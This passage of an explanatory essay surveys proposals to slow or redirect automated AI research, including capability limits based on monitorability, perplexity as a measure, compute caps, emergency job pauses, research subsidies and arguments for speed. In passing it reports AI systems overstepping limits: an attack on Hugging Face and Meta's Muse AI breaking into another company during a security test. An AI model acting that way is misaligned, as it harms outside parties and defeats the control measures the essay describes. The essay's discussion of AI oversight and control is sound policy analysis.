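A 90-day wait would leave just enough time for the hypothetical 12-week government review described earlier, while a 14-day wait would allow little more than automated tests. Neither wait limits how much each model can improve on the last. A company could also keep improving one model in small steps and deny that any step produced a new model, so the law would have to define a new model by what it can do or how much training it has had.

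In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose directly limiting how far AI's capabilities may surpass people's. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

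This would help with the second condition of control, because people cannot decide sensibly about a system they do not understand. But it requires a measure of capability that every company can use. OpenAI suggests perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

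Two equally good models can score differently if they divide text differently. Suppose one splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, while the other gives the passage the same total probability but splits it into 1,300 tokens. The second model's perplexity is only 5.9. Regulators could correct for this by averaging over letters instead of tokens, but other problems would remain. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

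Enforcement is the weakest part of both plans. OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce its limits or what governments would do. thezvi supports the mandatory risk reports in Amodei's plan but expects companies to write them to satisfy the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic already submits one safety framework under California law and follows another in practice.

By early December 2026 no binding American rule limited the pace of AI research. Six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The new Democratic-majority Congress may be more willing to pass an AI law, but President Trump could veto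 it, Punto Informatico points out.

International rules are further away. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, an Axios report from September 2026, describes a series of talks and a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. These could help each government learn about dangers, but neither has agreed to slow down. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and incident reports, which rivals would need to check each other's compliance with a limit.

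### Limits on computing power

Regulators can find chips more easily than new ideas, because advanced chips come from a few factories and run in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that a company uses only internally. To enforce the pause, the government could make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.

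The rule would have to count only chips serving outside customers, because a company's own AI researchers also run on chips that are "serving" a model. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule while continuing its research. A milder version might reserve 90% of the chips for customers and leave 10% for research. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's capacity could still run two million AI researchers, but they would have far fewer chips for experiments.

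Better software would gradually weaken the limit. If training methods kept doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, a company restricted to a tenth of its research chips would make up for the loss in about 15 months. The recovery would probably take longer, because finding more efficient methods requires experiments.

How much a legal limit on computing power would slow automated research depends on whether that research needs large experiments, which is uncertain. If it does, the limit would be very effective, though a shortage of chips would slow the research anyway. If small experiments are enough, an intelligence explosion is more likely and the limit would do less to prevent it.

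A regulator would also need to know what the chips are doing. Chan and colleagues suggest closer supervision of data centres that do automated AI research, and procedures for pausing particular jobs in an emergency. They also propose testing some systems on networks with no outside connection, which might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. These measures help with the third condition of control because an operator can carry out an order to stop a job within minutes. They require prior agreement on who may give the order and for what reasons.

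### Paying for a different direction

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. A society might, for example, develop vaccines faster than the tools for designing viruses. Slowing all AI research would instead delay useful and dangerous work alike.

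Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, showed how a temporary policy could permanently redirect innovation. In their model, researchers choose between clean and dirty technology, and the more advanced technology attracts more research. Suppose dirty technology is at level 4 and clean technology is at level 2, and research pays in proportion to the level. All researchers then work on dirty technology, which improves by 10% a year, and clean technology never catches up.

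Now suppose that the government more than doubles the reward for clean research. The researchers move, and clean energy improves from 2 by 10% a year while dirty energy stays at a level of 4. After eight years, clean energy has reached 2 × 1.1^8, or about 4.3. Clean research now pays better even without the subsidy, so the government can end the subsidy and the researchers will stay.

The result depends on how easily buyers can replace dirty energy with clean. If they can switch very easily, a temporary research subsidy may be enough to prevent an environmental disaster. If switching is harder, growth in clean energy also raises demand for dirty energy, and the government has to keep intervening. The model supports a pollution tax alongside the subsidy, because the subsidy alone does not make anyone pay for the damage caused in the meantime.

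AI researchers would change this calculation, partly because they could work much faster. If each field had ten improvements of 10% a year instead of one, the subsidy would have to last only about ten months, but delay would cost far more. At the human pace, a government that waited five years would have to multiply the payoff from clean research by 3.2, compared with 2 if it acted immediately. At ten times the pace, it would have to multiply the payoff by about 235. A slow legislature could therefore lose the chance to change direction cheaply, even if it eventually chose the right policy.

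AI systems that do research may also be easier to redirect than human researchers. A chemist who has spent 20 years on oil needs time to learn about batteries, whereas a company can give its AI systems a new goal and a new evaluator in an afternoon. This would weaken one cause of lock-in, researchers' specialised knowledge, but not others, such as existing pipelines and power stations. A subsidy meant to redirect research would have to influence the systems' owners, who decide what the systems work on.

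A more serious difficulty is that the model has a fixed number of researchers, so each one who moves to clean energy leaves dirty energy. A company with AI researchers can rent more chips and do both. If clean energy starts out half as advanced as dirty energy and both improve by 10% a year, it stays half as advanced. Governments would then need to tax or limit the dangerous research as well as subsidise the safe kind, unless chips were so scarce that more of one meant less of the other.

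Safety research does not always substitute for research that makes AI more capable. Solar power can replace coal power, but a method for monitoring AI agents does not replace the agents, and it may even lead companies to use more of them. A subsidy works better where a safe product can do the same job as a dangerous one. For example, a hospital could read scans with either a narrow tool or a general agent that can also send emails and run programs.

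Chan and colleagues suggest that governments steer innovation with tax incentives, computing time, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. They mention safety research and treatments for neglected diseases as possible targets. A promise to buy works well for a vaccine because doctors can test whether it prevents the disease, but it is harder to specify what counts as a successful method for keeping AI under control. A prize's criteria define success, so badly written ones would lead thousands of automated researchers to pursue the wrong goal.

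In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think that such payments would leave the main problem in place. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI with the same aim. They want governments to cap resource use, treat AI as a commons, and favour tools that help people over agents that act for them. A cap would deal with the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more. If engineers halve the energy needed for each answer but people ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by 50%.

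Another proposal is to replace optimisation with satisficing, which means stopping once a result is good enough. This could limit the damage from a faulty evaluator, since a search that stops early has less opportunity to exploit the fault. However, firms and countries that satisficed would have to compete with others that kept optimising.

### The case for speed

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei takes this harm seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI will one day prevent one death in a hundred. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone by at least one in 13,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have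 to be at least about one in 270.

Nobody can measure such small changes in risk. Delay also saves no lives if companies waste the time. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers could have learned little from them about the risks that worry him now. He believes another year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce those risks. That is plausible, but he has not shown that safety research would advance that quickly.

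The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not stop. Amodei himself earlier argued that authoritarian states would continue if democracies slowed down, and he still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

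A country that is ahead can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly published models are four months behind the best closed ones. If Chinese companies are also four months behind, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up about a third of its lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to prevent the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions could give the United States more time, but they could also make China less willing to agree to a joint limit. A long slowdown would need that agreement and a way to verify it, and neither exists yet.

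Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). A company can hold back a model when it notices a fault, but Meta does not notice every fault in time. According to KTVU, it disclosed in August that its Muse AI had broken into another company during a security test. A company also has less reason to delay when others would bear most of the harm.

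Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, criticised Amodei in June 2025, before the recent acceleration. He argued that companies should develop AI in the open instead of working in secret and telling everyone that the result is safe. Openness would help outsiders learn what is happening, but it would also make mistakes harder to reverse, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments could get some of the benefit by requiring companies to open their research to inspectors but not to publish their models.

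Whoever can slow automated innovation also gains power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Large companies might also welcome rules that only they can afford to follow. Legislators could reduce these risks by publishing the thresholds, applying them to every company above a certain level of capability, and letting courts review each order to stop. But unrestricted research could also concentrate power, since the first company to automate it fully might get far ahead of all the others. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent such concentration, but this is true only while the competitors have similar capabilities.

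Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, oppose slowing down because they consider full automation desirable as well as inevitable. If machines did all the work, people could be far richer and would not have to take jobs they disliked. Whether people did become richer would depend on who owned the machines and whether governments shared out the income. Even people who want full automation may have reason to reach it slowly. A country that automates in three years may have to keep the taxes and forms of ownership it started with, whereas one that takes 30 years can try out others while its workers can still strike and its government still depends on taxing their wages.
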